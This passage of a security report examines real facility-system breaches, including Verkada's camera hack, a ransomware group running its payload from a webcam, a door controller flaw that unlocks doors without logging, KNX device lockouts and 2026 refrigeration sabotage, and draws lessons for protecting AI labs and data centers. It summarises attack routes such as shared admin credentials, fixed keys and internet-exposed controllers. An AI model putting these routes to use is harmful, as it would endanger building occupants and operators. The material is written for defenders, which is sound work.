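### One account for every customer

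Verkada's customers manage their cameras through a web platform called Command. Support staff could also log in to it, for example to correct a picture that was too dark. According to Verkada's *Summary* of its investigation, the intruders entered through a misconfigured support server exposed to the internet and found an administrator's credentials there. Customers' strong passwords gave no protection, because these credentials bypassed Verkada's authorization system, including two-factor authentication, as the company acknowledged in its *Security Update* (2021), sent to customers on March 11.

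The US government sued Verkada in 2024 on a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) describes the account as having "Super Admin" privileges and attributes the breach to carelessness during a scheduled server update. Support staff might well need to see a customer's video when that customer asks for help, but no such request could have required access to every customer's video at once.

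Verkada had received warnings. In December 2020 an intruder installed malware on a different Verkada server, and the company found out more than two weeks later, when its cloud provider, Amazon, flagged the activity. The firm that investigated recommended stronger authentication and an end to shared accounts. A second firm reported critical gaps in February 2021, including in how Verkada handled administrator privileges. Verkada had only weeks to act on that second report before the intruders got in on March 8. (The company at first gave the date as March 7.)

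Verkada did not detect the intruders this time either. They told the press, and Verkada learned of the breach on March 9, when a news outlet asked for comment. The company cut off the intruders' access within two hours.

### What the intruders could see and what they opened

The intruders obtained footage from customers including Tesla and the internet services company Cloudflare, according to a Bloomberg story republished by The Japan Times (2021). They also saw inside hospitals, schools, prisons and Verkada's own offices. The Justice Department says they saw patients in psychiatric hospital beds, prisoners in their cells and young children at play.

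The intruders could have watched 150,000 cameras. Verkada said they may have accessed up to 4,530 of them, about 3 percent.

| What the intruders accessed | Verkada's count |
|---|---|
| Customers whose video or images they viewed | 97 of about 6,000 |
| Cameras they may have accessed | Up to 4,530 |
| Median viewing time per camera, at worst | 4 minutes |
| Longest viewing time for any camera | No more than 90 minutes |
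| Stored video archives | 87 |
| Customers whose badge data they may have accessed | 8 |
| Customers whose Wi-Fi credentials they accessed | 8 |

Verkada's logs were too limited to show exactly how much live video the intruders watched, so the company counted even cameras that had sent only a small preview image. Its count is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Verkada's *Security Update* (April 26, 2021) says that Mandiant, a security company that Verkada's lawyers hired, reached consistent findings.

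The Justice Department also wrote of "thousands" of cameras, but its list of stolen data is longer and includes audio recordings, floor plans, maps of camera locations and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords). The department attributes this list to Verkada's internal investigation, yet Verkada said in its published report that it had found no evidence that the intruders reached the store of password hashes for Command. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided which account was right.

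Short viewing times are only mildly reassuring, since an intruder can photograph a whiteboard in a few seconds. Verkada's software could also search recordings for a person by face or clothing color, and the intruders ran 15 searches for people at five organizations. Such searches let an intruder follow one employee through a building without watching hours of video.

### Whether they reached the customers' own networks

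The intruders could also run commands on the cameras. Commercial Integrator's *Thousands of Security Cameras Compromised by Verkada Breach* (2021) reported that this let them into the internal networks of some customers. Verkada found that the intruders had sent commands to 25 cameras at six customers. The commands were basic checks, such as finding which user account the camera was running under. The company found no sign of lateral movement in its logs.

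The day after the breach became public, Cloudflare wrote in *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* (Graham-Cumming, 2021) that the hack affected "the cameras and nothing else." The cameras watched entrances, exits and main walkways at five offices, which had been closed for almost a year because of the pandemic. Cloudflare's logs show that the intruder mostly used the cameras to look up their own internet addresses and also tried an administration page that did not exist.

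Graham-Cumming did not dispute a Twitter user's claim that the intruders controlled a machine inside Cloudflare's network, but argued that this gained them very little. Cloudflare treats its office network as no more trustworthy than the public internet, an approach known as zero trust, and staff need a physical security key to open internal applications wherever they work. Graham-Cumming conceded that "the outcome could have been different" at a company that trusts every machine in the office.

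Cloudflare sells zero trust products, and the post advertises them, but its logs are specific and agree with Verkada's. The intruders hardly tried to go further, which is a larger problem with treating the breach as proof that zero trust works. They had less than two days and seem to have wanted publicity.

According to the timeline in the same post, someone first accessed Cloudflare's cameras at 14:51 UTC on March 8. A reporter contacted the company at 17:50 the next day, and Cloudflare disconnected the cameras at 21:22, more than an hour after Verkada had shut the intruders out. Cloudflare's monitoring had captured the unusual connections, but nothing in the timeline suggests that anyone there acted on them before outsiders alerted the company.

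The intruders also downloaded old recordings from the lobby of the San Francisco office. Cloudflare had saved these from July 2020 for a theft investigation. It normally deletes video after 30 days, and the intruders could not get the footage it had already deleted.

### The criminal charges and the FTC order

On March 18, 2021, a US grand jury indicted Tillie Kottmann, a 21-year-old Swiss hacker, on charges of conspiracy, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft covering dozens of alleged hacks since 2019. Just over a week earlier, Kottmann had taken credit for helping to break into Verkada (O'Brien, 2021, *U.S. charges Swiss 'hacktivist' for data theft and leaks*).

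Verkada wrote that the indictment of Kottmann concerned activity before the camera breach. Prosecutors had first charged Kottmann in September 2020, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington's *Swiss Hacker indicted for conspiracy, wire fraud, and aggravated identity theft*. That announcement mentions a hacked "security device manufacturer," but the company was in Washington State and was hacked in February 2020. Kottmann was in Lucerne at the time of the indictment, and the charges are allegations.

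The civil case ended on September 4, 2024, when a judge signed the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024). The order requires Verkada to run a security program for 20 years, with an outside assessment every two years. Verkada must limit employees and contractors to the access their jobs require, which addresses the main failure of 2021. It must also hire testers at least once a year to try to break into its networks. Verkada neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

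Verkada also paid $2.95 million, which the FTC obtained over unlawful marketing emails, not the breach. For instance, Verkada had ignored requests to unsubscribe.

### Many buildings that depend on one supplier

Verkada was a single point of failure for its customers. They had separate buildings, networks and passwords, but one mistake at the supplier exposed all of them. Their reliance on Verkada extended beyond cameras, because the company also sells door controls. The Justice Department pointed out that customers had no way to discover the weakness themselves. In July 2021, after Verkada's repairs, an outside assessor found another flaw that let attackers retrieve other organizations' video.

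Central control also has advantages. After learning of the breach, Verkada checked the firmware on every customer device and restarted them all, without customers having to do anything. At the Sydney office, by contrast, nobody had installed the patch. A small business that would never update its cameras may be better off with a cloud service, even after the Verkada breach. An AI lab is a more attractive target and has security staff, so it has better reason to keep its video on its own servers, provided that someone there installs the patches.

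Cloud connections can also undermine a firewall. In October 2026 Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned that hackers had compromised cameras and video recorders made by the Chinese company Dahua, changed their settings and created new user accounts. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras*, reported that the hackers appeared to be using a feature that lets owners view their cameras through Dahua's cloud, even when the cameras are behind a firewall. The team did not say how many devices were affected or who was responsible. Nothing in the warning suggests a break-in at Dahua itself, so a cloud service can expose customers even when the manufacturer's systems are intact.

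### The Akira group's use of a camera

*Camera off*, which the security consultancy S-RM published on March 5, 2025, describes a case in which criminals used a camera only as a computer. The attacker was Akira, a group that encrypts organizations' files and demands payment. The report does not name the victim. Akira was behind 15 percent of the incidents S-RM handled in 2024.

The group had already entered the network through a remote access system and copied data out. The victim's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on individual computers and watches for malicious programs, blocked the group's attempt to run its ransomware on a server. The group then took over a poorly secured webcam on the same network and ran the ransomware from there, encrypting files across the network.

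The group got around the defenses by using the camera, which had no EDR and, S-RM suspects, too little storage to hold any. The camera's operating system could still run the group's software. The security team wasn't monitoring the camera, so nobody noticed the surge in traffic from it to the server. The network also allowed the camera to communicate with that server. A camera has to send video to a recorder or a cloud service, but it is hard to see why it would need to change files on an office server.

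All the evidence comes from S-RM. IT Brew (2025) also covered the case, but its report is based on an interview with the consultancy's Steve Ross and so does not independently confirm the account. S-RM does not say what the webcam was for. It may have been in a meeting room and unrelated to building security, but the group could have used a security camera with the same weaknesses in the same way.

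S-RM advises putting such devices on a separate network that servers and staff computers can't reach, monitoring their traffic, and keeping them patched. It also suggests switching them off when they are not in use, which is sensible for a webcam but impractical for a camera that guards a door, since it has to stay on.

A lab hit this way could lose access to its code, experiment records and office systems for days or weeks, though good backups would limit the damage. An unmonitored camera would be more dangerous on a network that also led to the model weights, because an intruder could work from it without setting off the alarms on ordinary computers. The camera itself holds nothing of great value, so the lab's potential losses would depend on how well it had segmented its network. In the ransomware case, the group stole the data before it touched the camera.

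### Russian intelligence and the cameras along Dutch roads

Separating the camera network from other networks does not stop an intruder who gains access to the cameras from viewing their footage. On July 10, 2026, the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and MIVD, warned that Russia was spying through internet-connected cameras. According to the AIVD, at least one Russian service was doing this in the Netherlands, in other EU and NATO countries and in Ukraine. *Dutch Intelligence Warns Russia Uses Hacked IP Cameras for Military Espionage* (Paganini, 2026) described the operation as ongoing.

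The Dutch cameras were few and privately owned, and stood along routes used to transport military goods. Nieuws.nl's *Russische dienst hackt IP-camera's langs militaire routes* (2026) reported that the two services warned the owners so that they could secure the cameras. Three days later the Netherlands summoned the Russian ambassador, according to NL Times' *Netherlands summons Russian ambassador over Russia's hacking of military supply routes* (2026). France, Germany and Finland also summoned Russian ambassadors over related concerns about espionage and sabotage.

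The services drew on their own intelligence, which outsiders can't readily check, but other governments had described the same practice a year earlier. In a joint advisory of May 2025, hosted by IC3, the FBI's internet crime center, they named a Russian military intelligence unit that had targeted cameras at Ukrainian border crossings to track aid shipments. The unit "likely" also used private cameras near military sites and rail stations, according to a passage of the advisory quoted by The Washington Times (2025). Most of the cameras the unit tried were much closer to the front than those in the Dutch cases. About 81 percent were in Ukraine and most of the rest were in neighboring countries, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian Hackers Target Western Firms Aiding Ukraine, Spy on Shipments*.

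Russia probably had no interest in the owners of these cameras, which happened to have a useful view. Similarly, a poultry farmer in northern Israel noticed that the language setting on the camera over the chicken coop had changed to Arabic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal investigation. The camera also showed an area near the Lebanese border where Israeli forces operated. The authorities helped the farmer secure the camera and change its angle, according to InternetUA's *Хакери перетворюють звичайні веб-камери на інструмент військової розвідки* (2026).

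A lab should therefore consider its neighbors' cameras as well as its own. A camera across the street could record equipment deliveries and the times at which staff come and go. A camera inside the lab could record an unreleased result on a screen, a training method on a whiteboard or the code someone enters at a door. A competitor could use the training method without obtaining the weights, and the lab could not make the method secret again.

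None of the intruders in these cases is known to have read a password or a research idea off a camera. The Russian operation used cameras to watch trucks and trains, so the danger to a lab's research is an inference from what cameras can see, while the Akira case documents the other kind of harm. The inference is still strong enough to affect where cameras go. Cloudflare's watched doors and walkways, where there is less to read than at a desk, and a draft standard for RAND's SL5 bans cameras from protected rooms. But a ban can make insiders harder to catch, and Cloudflare had kept its old lobby footage because of a theft.

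## Door and badge systems: Google's door controllers in 2018 and the attack on Johnson Controls in 2023

A hacked badge system may let an intruder walk into a room. In July 2017 David Tomaschik, a security engineer at Google, found a way to open doors on a system Google used without a valid badge and without leaving an entry in the log. The finding became widely known in 2018, when he gave a talk about it at the hacker conference DEF CON. There is no public evidence that a criminal ever used the flaw.

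The door controllers came from Software House, which belongs to Johnson Controls, a major maker of alarms and building controls. Johnson Controls suffered a ransomware attack in 2023, and a 2021 attack locked an engineering firm out of the controls it had installed in a German office building. No public evidence connects either attack to the flaw in the door controllers.

### Opening a door without a badge

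In *I'm the One Who Doesn't Knock*, Tomaschik describes finding the flaw during a red team exercise, in which a company's own staff attack it to find weaknesses. In the equipment Google used, the door controller sends unlock commands over a network to a circuit board connected to the badge reader.

The design fault was that all the devices used the same fixed encryption key and had no other way to check that a message came from a genuine device. Tomaschik (2017) wrote in *CVE-2017-17704 Broken Cryptography in iStar Ultra & IP-ACM by Software House* that anyone on the same network could therefore unlock doors or stop valid badges from working. According to the abstract of the DEF CON talk, IoT Village's *I'm the One Who Doesn't Knock*, the door opened without any contact with the central database, and no event was logged.

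Tomaschik's own accounts describe a working demonstration on this type of device by someone who already had access to its network. They don't establish that he tried every door on Google's campus in Sunnyvale, California, or that an outsider without that access could have opened one. Some press coverage, based on a Forbes article, went further. Gizmodo's *A Google Engineer Discovered a Vulnerability Letting Him Take Control of Keycard-Controlled Doors* reported that he had proved he could bypass any keycard lock on the campus.

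Software House had advertised the connection as protected by AES-256, a strong and widely trusted encryption method. The claim was accurate, but AES-256 gives little protection if every customer has the same key. A buyer could hardly have learned from the product literature that the key was shared.

### Why the old boards could not be patched

Tomaschik told Software House about the flaw on July 19, 2017. In late August the company acknowledged it and told him that existing hardware could not be fixed. Google's deadline for a private fix passed in October, and Tomaschik published a description of the flaw in December without the working attack.

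Software House told customers about the flaw in early January 2018 and released a new version of the door board in early February, according to a statement it gave to Sophos News for *Knock, knock* (2018). When it told customers, the company had known about the flaw for more than five months and the public for about two weeks.

The old boards did not have enough memory for the new encryption, so an owner who wanted the fix had to buy and install new hardware. Replacing them is a lot of work in a building with hundreds of doors, and owners have little day-to-day reason to do it because the old boards still let authorized people in. The number of old boards still in use is not publicly known.

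Better encryption would not have been a simple addition even with more memory. In his talk, Tomaschik went through several ways for door devices to prove their identity, and each had a drawback:

- The manufacturer could give every device a certificate, a digital proof of identity. But devices would then trust any other unit the manufacturer had sold, including one that an attacker had bought.
- The customer could install its own certificate on each device, which may be impractical across a large site.
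- Devices could request certificates automatically when first switched on, but this is only safe if nobody hostile is on the network at that moment.

Websites solve a similar problem with certificates tied to their domain names, but a door board may have no domain name and should not be able to reach the internet to check a certificate.

Sophos News reported that Google protected its offices by segmenting the network. Tomaschik recommended that other owners do the same, and segmentation is probably the best option for anyone who can't replace the boards soon.

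Tomaschik also warned in 2017 that the product probably had more flaws, since he had tested it without access to its design. In 2024 a researcher at Dragos, an industrial security company, reported that several models in the same family of controllers lacked an authentication check on an important function, according to CISA's *Johnson Controls Software House iStar Door Controller* (2024). One of them, the iSTAR Pro, was no longer supported and would get no more firmware updates, but owners could block the affected communication with a physical switch on the board (CISA, 2024).

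Newer models had problems too. CISA's *Johnson Controls iSTAR Ultra, iSTAR Ultra SE, iSTAR Ultra G2* (2025) warned that an attacker might be able to change a controller's firmware and get into the space it protects. CISA reported that Johnson Controls again suggested customers consider upgrading to a newer unit. A lab that buys a badge system should therefore expect to replace parts of it during the building's life and budget for that when it signs the contract.

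### The 2023 attack on Johnson Controls

Johnson Controls installs much of its own fire, security, heating and cooling equipment, according to its annual report to investors, the *FY2024 Form 10-K* (2024). To do this work, it needs to know how its customers' buildings are laid out and protected. The worry after the 2023 attack was that intruders had taken what it knew about its customers, whereas the Target intruders had misused a contractor's login.

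Johnson Controls noticed the attack on September 24, 2023. According to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2025), its investigators later determined that the intruder had been in some of its systems since February 1, nearly eight months earlier, and kept access until September 30. The intruder stole data and then ran ransomware on part of the company's internal IT. The notice to people whose personal information was in the stolen data is dated June 30, 2025, 21 months after the company discovered the attack. Johnson Controls said it took that long because of the amount and complexity of the data it had to review.

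The attack reduced net income by $27 million in the last three months of 2023, Cybersecurity Dive reported from the company's quarterly filing. Response and repairs accounted for $23 million, and lost or deferred revenue for the other $4 million. The company expected more expenses through the rest of its fiscal year. But insurance covered enough that the company reported no material effect on net income for the full year, according to an extract in Board Cybersecurity's *Johnson Controls International plc 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024). These figures exclude any cost to customers.

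Johnson Controls also said in early 2024 that it had seen no evidence that the attack affected its digital products, including Metasys, its building management system. This finding was provisional, as the investigation was still under way. As far as is publicly known, the attackers disrupted the company's own ordering, shipping and billing but did not reach the controls in any building.

#### Floor plans on a supplier's servers

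Within days of the attack, Department of Homeland Security (DHS) officials were trying to find out whether it had exposed security information about their buildings. Johnson Controls held sensitive contracts that "depict the physical security of many DHS facilities," according to an internal memo obtained by CNN (Alvarez and Lyngaas, 2023, *DHS investigating whether floor plans and other security information were exposed*). The memo told staff to assume that the company kept DHS floor plans and security information on its servers.

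It was unclear whether the intruders had accessed any of this, and the company declined to tell CNN what DHS data it stored. Johnson Controls has since confirmed that data was stolen, but there is no public confirmation that it included floor plans, so the episode is only weak evidence that anyone stole them. DHS, a large customer, did not know which of its offices might be affected, which is good evidence that it did not know what its supplier held.

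An AI lab could easily be in the same position. Its integrator may have drawings that show the locations of server rooms, alarm sensors and locked doors, and may keep them for years after finishing the job. Unlike a stolen password, which a lab can change in minutes, the location of a server room is hard to change. The lab can ask its suppliers what they keep, require them to delete what they no longer need, and leave the most sensitive rooms unlabeled on drawings for contractors who don't need the full detail.

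SecurityWeek reported that a group called Dark Angels claimed responsibility and said it had taken 27 terabytes of data. The group apparently demanded $51 million. Criminals demanding a ransom have reason to exaggerate, and CNN could not confirm who was behind the attack. If the figure is right, though, there is less reason to hope that someone would notice the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Spread over the whole period of access, 27 terabytes is a little over 110 gigabytes a day, about ten times what the Target intruders took in two weeks. But the intruders may have taken it all in the last few days, in which case Johnson Controls may have noticed quite quickly.

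### The German building that stopped obeying its installer

In October 2021 a German engineering firm lost contact with hundreds of light switches, motion detectors, shutter controls and other devices in a system it had built for a client's office building. The firm called in Limes Security, an Austrian company that specializes in industrial systems. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reported that Limes found someone had erased the programming from about three-quarters of the devices and locked them with a password. The password feature was meant to protect the devices from unwanted changes.

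In *House of Br1cks*, Eberstaller, one of the investigators, reports that the lights, heating, ventilation and shutters stopped working, and that a dentist's equipment failed because it lost its compressed air. For several weeks, people turned the lights on and off at the circuit breakers. The manufacturers said the devices could not be repaired and recommended replacing them, at a cost of more than $100,000.

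Limes recovered the password from one of the devices. The attackers had used the same password throughout the building, and the engineering firm still had a copy of the original programming, so the firm got the system running again within half an hour of entering the password. Recovery would have been much harder if each device had had its own password. A lab can't count on attackers reusing a password, but it can keep a copy of its controllers' programming somewhere an intruder on the building network can't reach.

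The attack caused a loss of control. There is no sign that the attackers entered the building, opened a door or stole data, and they left no ransom note, so their aim is unclear. Dark Reading reported as fact that they got in through a connection left open to the internet, but Eberstaller presented this only as a theory, because the system had kept no logs and nobody had recorded the network traffic. The theory is plausible, since a second firm that contacted Limes that December also suspected an internet connection. In that building, a device installed for the construction phase should have been removed at handover, but everyone forgot about it. A lab that is putting up buildings quickly could make the same mistake.

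The German attack was part of a wider problem with KNX, a standard for building controls that is common in Europe and much rarer in the US. In November 2021, the equipment maker Schneider Electric's *Cyber Attacks against KNX Systems Improperly Exposed to the Internet* (2021) confirmed reports of similar attacks. Two years later, CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023) warned that owners could lose access to a device and might have no way to reset it. On July 15, 2026, CISA (2026) added the weakness to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

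There is no software patch, and scans still find more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable KNX systems on the internet, mainly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, according to Inside Lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026). The number of victims is unknown. CISA cited only "evidence of active exploitation" and did not say when or where it had occurred, so its listing does not confirm, as Inside Lighting says it does, that the attacks never stopped. Owners can protect themselves by keeping these systems off the internet and setting the password before an attacker does.

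### Why a missing log entry matters

Labs and other secure sites often have rules about who may be in a room together. Under a two-person rule, nobody may be there alone, so that one dishonest employee can't copy or change something unseen. Under an escort rule, a visitor must stay with a member of staff. The draft standard for SL5 includes two-person rules, which depend on a lab's ability to tell who was in the room.

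A badge system can support such a rule by keeping the door locked until two people have presented valid badges, or by recording each entry so that someone can check afterward. The flaw Tomaschik found would undermine both methods, because an attacker could open the door without a badge and the log would contain no record of the entry.

According to Gizmodo, Google told Forbes it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before Tomaschik. But 9to5Google's *Google campus doors hacked, allowed unauthorized entry* pointed out that the attack left no trace in the security logs, so the logs could not show whether anyone had used it. Google's statement may well be true, and the company may have had other evidence, such as video.

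An incomplete log can also mislead an investigation. If a research document leaks from a locked room, investigators will probably start with the people whose badges opened the door that week. An intruder who left no entry would not be on that list, and the people on it would come under suspicion. Tomaschik reported missing entries, not false ones, so his finding is not evidence that an attacker could frame a particular employee.

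The main obstacle to using the flaw was getting onto the door network. That may be fairly easy for an insider, and two-person rules are meant to restrain insiders. Segmentation has to keep outsiders and all lab staff off the door network, except the few who maintain it.

Even if nobody hacks it, a badge log can be wrong about who entered, because someone can hold the door for a colleague or lend them a card. A lab that relies on a two-person rule therefore needs a second record, such as a camera outside the door or a sensor that registers each opening. If the sensor registers an opening with no matching entry in the badge log, someone should find out why the same day.

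Having both badge records and video is much less useful if an intruder can alter both at once. The Verkada intruders may have accessed some customers' badge data as well as their video. A lab that buys both systems from one supplier, or lets one administrator manage both, saves some work but loses much of the benefit of having two records.

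## Cooling and power: the refrigeration attacks of 2026 and data center failures

In 2026 hackers took over refrigeration controllers in Israel and across Europe, ruining large amounts of food and destroying some of the machinery. These are clearer examples of damage done through a facility network than the attack on the German office building, where most of the equipment worked again once the engineers had the password. No AI lab is known to have been a victim, but AI data centers also use computers to control their cooling.

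### The Israeli food plant

One morning in May, the office printers at a large Israeli food plant started printing threats. According to NPR's *A new cold war* (2026), staff then found a data-wiping program on the company's computers, and an engineer smelled smoke coming from the industrial freezers. The compressors, which pump refrigerant around the cooling system, were beyond repair, and the food had spoiled. The company stopped work for over a week while it waited for parts from abroad.

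Omri Segev Moyal, who heads Profero, the Israeli firm that handled the response, has not named the client. He told NPR that the hackers had altered the freezer controllers' safety limits, changed the login details, turned off alerts and destroyed evidence in the middle of the night. They evidently reached both the office computers and the freezers, but it is unclear from NPR's account which they reached first, and therefore whether they got in through the freezers.

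Sending commands to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but the refrigeration engineering knowledge needed to tell what will wreck a compressor is scarce, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Moyal believes AI is making that knowledge easier to get. Moyal said the hackers went very quickly from experimenting to understanding the system, and tried more settings in a short time than a human could. The number of attempts is weak evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can also try settings quickly, but the speed at which the hackers learned is more suggestive.

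Smaller attacks had happened before. In March, a video posted online showed thawed meat at a small chain of kosher grocery stores in Israel, apparently after a hack. Preminger of Claroty told the Israeli news site CTech about a supermarket that lost all its refrigerated stock to hackers, which may be the same case, and said many groups go after such "low-hanging fruit."

### Supermarkets and blood banks in Europe

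Hackers targeted refrigeration controllers on US military bases in August, NPR reported. The largest attack came in France on the night of October 11. It hit around 700 grocery stores and caused at least 15 fires, according to a French government report summarized in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). It also hit butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing cooperatives. The temperature in one Gradignan supermarket rose to about 50°C, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026).

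One supermarket owner estimated that the attack could cost tens of millions of euros nationwide, according to *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026). This is one victim's guess, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

A second wave followed on the night of November 1, also a Sunday. It hit more than 100 establishments, from small markets to IKEA stores, in at least 11 European countries. British authorities confirmed only attempted break-ins, at meat-processing businesses.

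That same night, hackers changed the settings of cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service. Coker (2026), in *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks*, wrote that the rooms were "turned to a boiling temperature of 110°C." According to Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire*, however, the hackers reprogrammed the rooms to reach 110°C, but staff intervened before they got that hot. There are no reports that the rooms came close to that temperature. Staff moved some of the blood to other units.

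DomainTools Investigations credits independent monitoring with saving the blood products. At the Israeli plant, by contrast, the hackers had turned off the alerts, and the engineer found out from the smoke. A data center can protect itself as the blood service did, with temperature sensors that raise an alarm independently of the cooling controls. These sensors cost little compared with the equipment they monitor.

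Coker describes the blood service attack as targeting Coolworld, a refrigeration equipment provider. If the hackers did go through Coolworld, the security of all three sites depended on one supplier, as it did for Verkada's customers.

### Who blames whom

Profero attributes the attack on the food plant to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it says the Iranian state directs. Moyal is confident of this, citing forensic data and the group's own claims. In October the group released a video, which NPR has seen. It includes surveillance footage of the plant's employees finding the printed threats, footage that a group uninvolved in the attack could hardly have obtained.

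In a November 9 report, France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. France's cybersecurity agency, military cyber command and two intelligence services produced the report through a joint center. Their evidence included traces of Farsi text, and tools and infrastructure that the unit had used to scout other industrial equipment. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into the unit's head and two deputies and requested international arrest warrants. Iran's UN mission did not answer Satter and Stargardter's request for comment, and Iran routinely denies such operations.

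The French attribution is firm, but outsiders cannot check all of it. The link to earlier scouting is better evidence than the Farsi text, which is easy to plant.

If both attributions are right, two different Iranian units were probably involved. NPR connects Cyber Isnaad Front to an operation against Israel's delegation at the 2024 Paris Olympics, and the French report attributes what appears to be the same operation to the Shahid Shoostari unit. That unit and Shahid Kaveh both belong to the Revolutionary Guards' Electronic and Cyber Center, according to the report, so they may well share methods. Moyal sees the attacks as one campaign, practiced on Israel and then extended to Europe and the US.

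Responsibility for the November wave is much less clear, because the French report does not cover it. Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, released a video on November 4 claiming to have hacked the refrigeration equipment. *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?* (Shakirov, 2026) reports that they offered no evidence and made the claim only after someone else had suggested they were responsible. DomainTools Investigations adds that all the details in the video were already public.

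Romania's national cybersecurity director said that the attacks were technically unsophisticated and that a state was not suspected. This need not contradict France, since the Romanian incidents came to light during the second wave, which may have involved different attackers. The lack of sophistication is also weak evidence against state involvement, because a state has no reason to use a sophisticated method when a simple one works.

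### Controllers left online and unpatched

The attackers targeted two product lines, Danfoss's AK-SM controllers and Copeland's Dixell-branded XWEB controllers. Both manage refrigeration for a whole store or warehouse. Claroty's researchers had found flaws in both and reported them to the manufacturers. Danfoss released a fix in August 2025 and Copeland in February 2026, according to Cooling Post's *Keeping systems safe from cyber attacks*, and both companies say they informed the affected customers. Owners of the Danfoss equipment had about 14 months to install the update before the French attack.

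Sekoia, a French security company that ran decoy controllers to observe the attacks, concluded that the attackers exploited unpatched Danfoss equipment. DomainTools Investigations instead blames default passwords and settings. Both could be true at different sites, but the difference matters to owners because installing the patch doesn't change a default password. Sekoia has more direct evidence about the Danfoss controllers but did not examine the Copeland ones. In both accounts, the attackers could reach the controllers because the owners had left them open to the internet.

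On November 5 CISA, the FBI and three other US agencies published a fact sheet that warned of attacks on refrigeration worldwide. They told owners to:

- take controllers off the internet, or put them behind a firewall if remote access is necessary
- separate them from business networks
- replace default passwords and equipment that no longer gets updates
- limit which machines can change settings
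- keep tested backups offline.

IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) points out that the fact sheet names no manufacturer, flaw or attacker. An owner who read only the fact sheet would not learn that Danfoss and Copeland had already issued fixes.

Many owners had acted by then. According to Coker, the internet-scanning company Censys reported the same day that the number of exposed Danfoss and Copeland controllers of these types had fallen by 53 percent, which left almost half still online after two waves of attacks.

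### Are data centers better protected?

The controllers in the 2026 refrigeration attacks are for supermarkets, cold stores and similar businesses, and many of them accepted connections from anywhere on the internet. Such direct exposure was rare in the data centers Claroty studied, so an intruder would normally have to break into another system first.

Data centers also have spare equipment, whereas a supermarket seldom has a second set of freezers. Data center designers usually include at least one more chiller or pump than the building needs, so the rest can carry the load when one fails or undergoes maintenance. In a power cut, the UPS takes over until generators start.

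Both European waves came on a Sunday night, when most shops are closed, but a large data center has technicians on duty day and night who can often run the cooling by hand if the controls malfunction. Server chips also slow down when they get too hot and eventually shut off, whatever the building management system is doing. This makes permanent damage less likely, but the servers stop working when their chips shut off.

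Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Spare equipment works well when machines fail one at a time and for unrelated reasons, but Claroty warns that backup hardware may have the same weaknesses as the equipment it backs up, which can give operators a false sense of security. If the same server controls two chillers that run the same software, one malicious command can affect both. In the French attack, a single weakness affected about 700 stores in one night.

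Data center staff also have less time to react, because a room of tightly packed AI chips can overheat within minutes of losing cooling, while frozen food stays cold for hours. DomainTools Investigations notes that the attackers could do their damage with ordinary controller functions that a technician might use on any working day, such as changing the temperature. These commands may not look suspicious, and software that only looks for malicious programs would miss them. An operator therefore has to know who is allowed to change the settings, and when.

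The supermarkets were probably chosen because they were easy to attack. A government that wanted to delay a rival's AI project would have reason to put far more effort into attacking one data center than anyone put into attacking one supermarket. The 2026 attacks are therefore good evidence that hackers can and will damage cooling equipment, but they provide little evidence of how well a well-run data center would cope with a determined attacker.

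Attacks that aren't aimed specifically at cooling can also disrupt it. Cooling Post reported in 2026 that ransomware at a health facility in Winnipeg, Canada, had disrupted several building systems, including the heating and air conditioning.

### Killnet's claim about backup power

The attackers in France also targeted Schneider Electric devices at several small hydroelectric plants on the same occasion. The French authorities described the disruption there as moderate.

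In April 2026, the pro-Russian hacking group Killnet made a much larger claim about power equipment, saying it had access to 120,000 UPS devices on 6,000 networks. Claroty attributes this to the threat intelligence company Vecert, which reported that the group had attacked Alpha Technologies, a supplier of backup power, and a French data center called STOR, and had stolen energy and monitoring data.

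Claroty calls this "a significant breach with potential global impact," but its evidence is weak. It reproduces screens from the attackers that show the status and location of equipment, and a caption describes their control as "alleged." An account that can view devices but not operate them could show the same screens. Claroty mentions no site that lost power. Killnet is best known for knocking websites offline with floods of traffic, and similar hacking groups often exaggerate.

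The claimed number is possible. It works out at 20 devices per network, which might fit a supplier's service for monitoring its customers' batteries. By breaking into such a service, the hackers could have seen many devices without entering 6,000 networks one by one. This explanation is a guess, and there is no public confirmation that the claim is true. Claroty's own data give a better idea of ordinary exposure. Of the 16,057 data center UPS devices in its data, 86 were directly on the internet, and 86 percent used insecure protocols.

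### Two data center accidents in 2025

Accidents are a better guide to what happens when a data center loses cooling or power, because their consequences are well documented. Two large accidents happened within about two months of each other.

On the evening of November 27, 2025, cooling failed at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois. The exchange company CME Group, which ran its main trading systems there, halted trading in futures on stocks, government bonds, oil and gold for more than ten hours. CME had sold the building to CyrusOne in 2016 and leased space in it, so it relied on CyrusOne for cooling.

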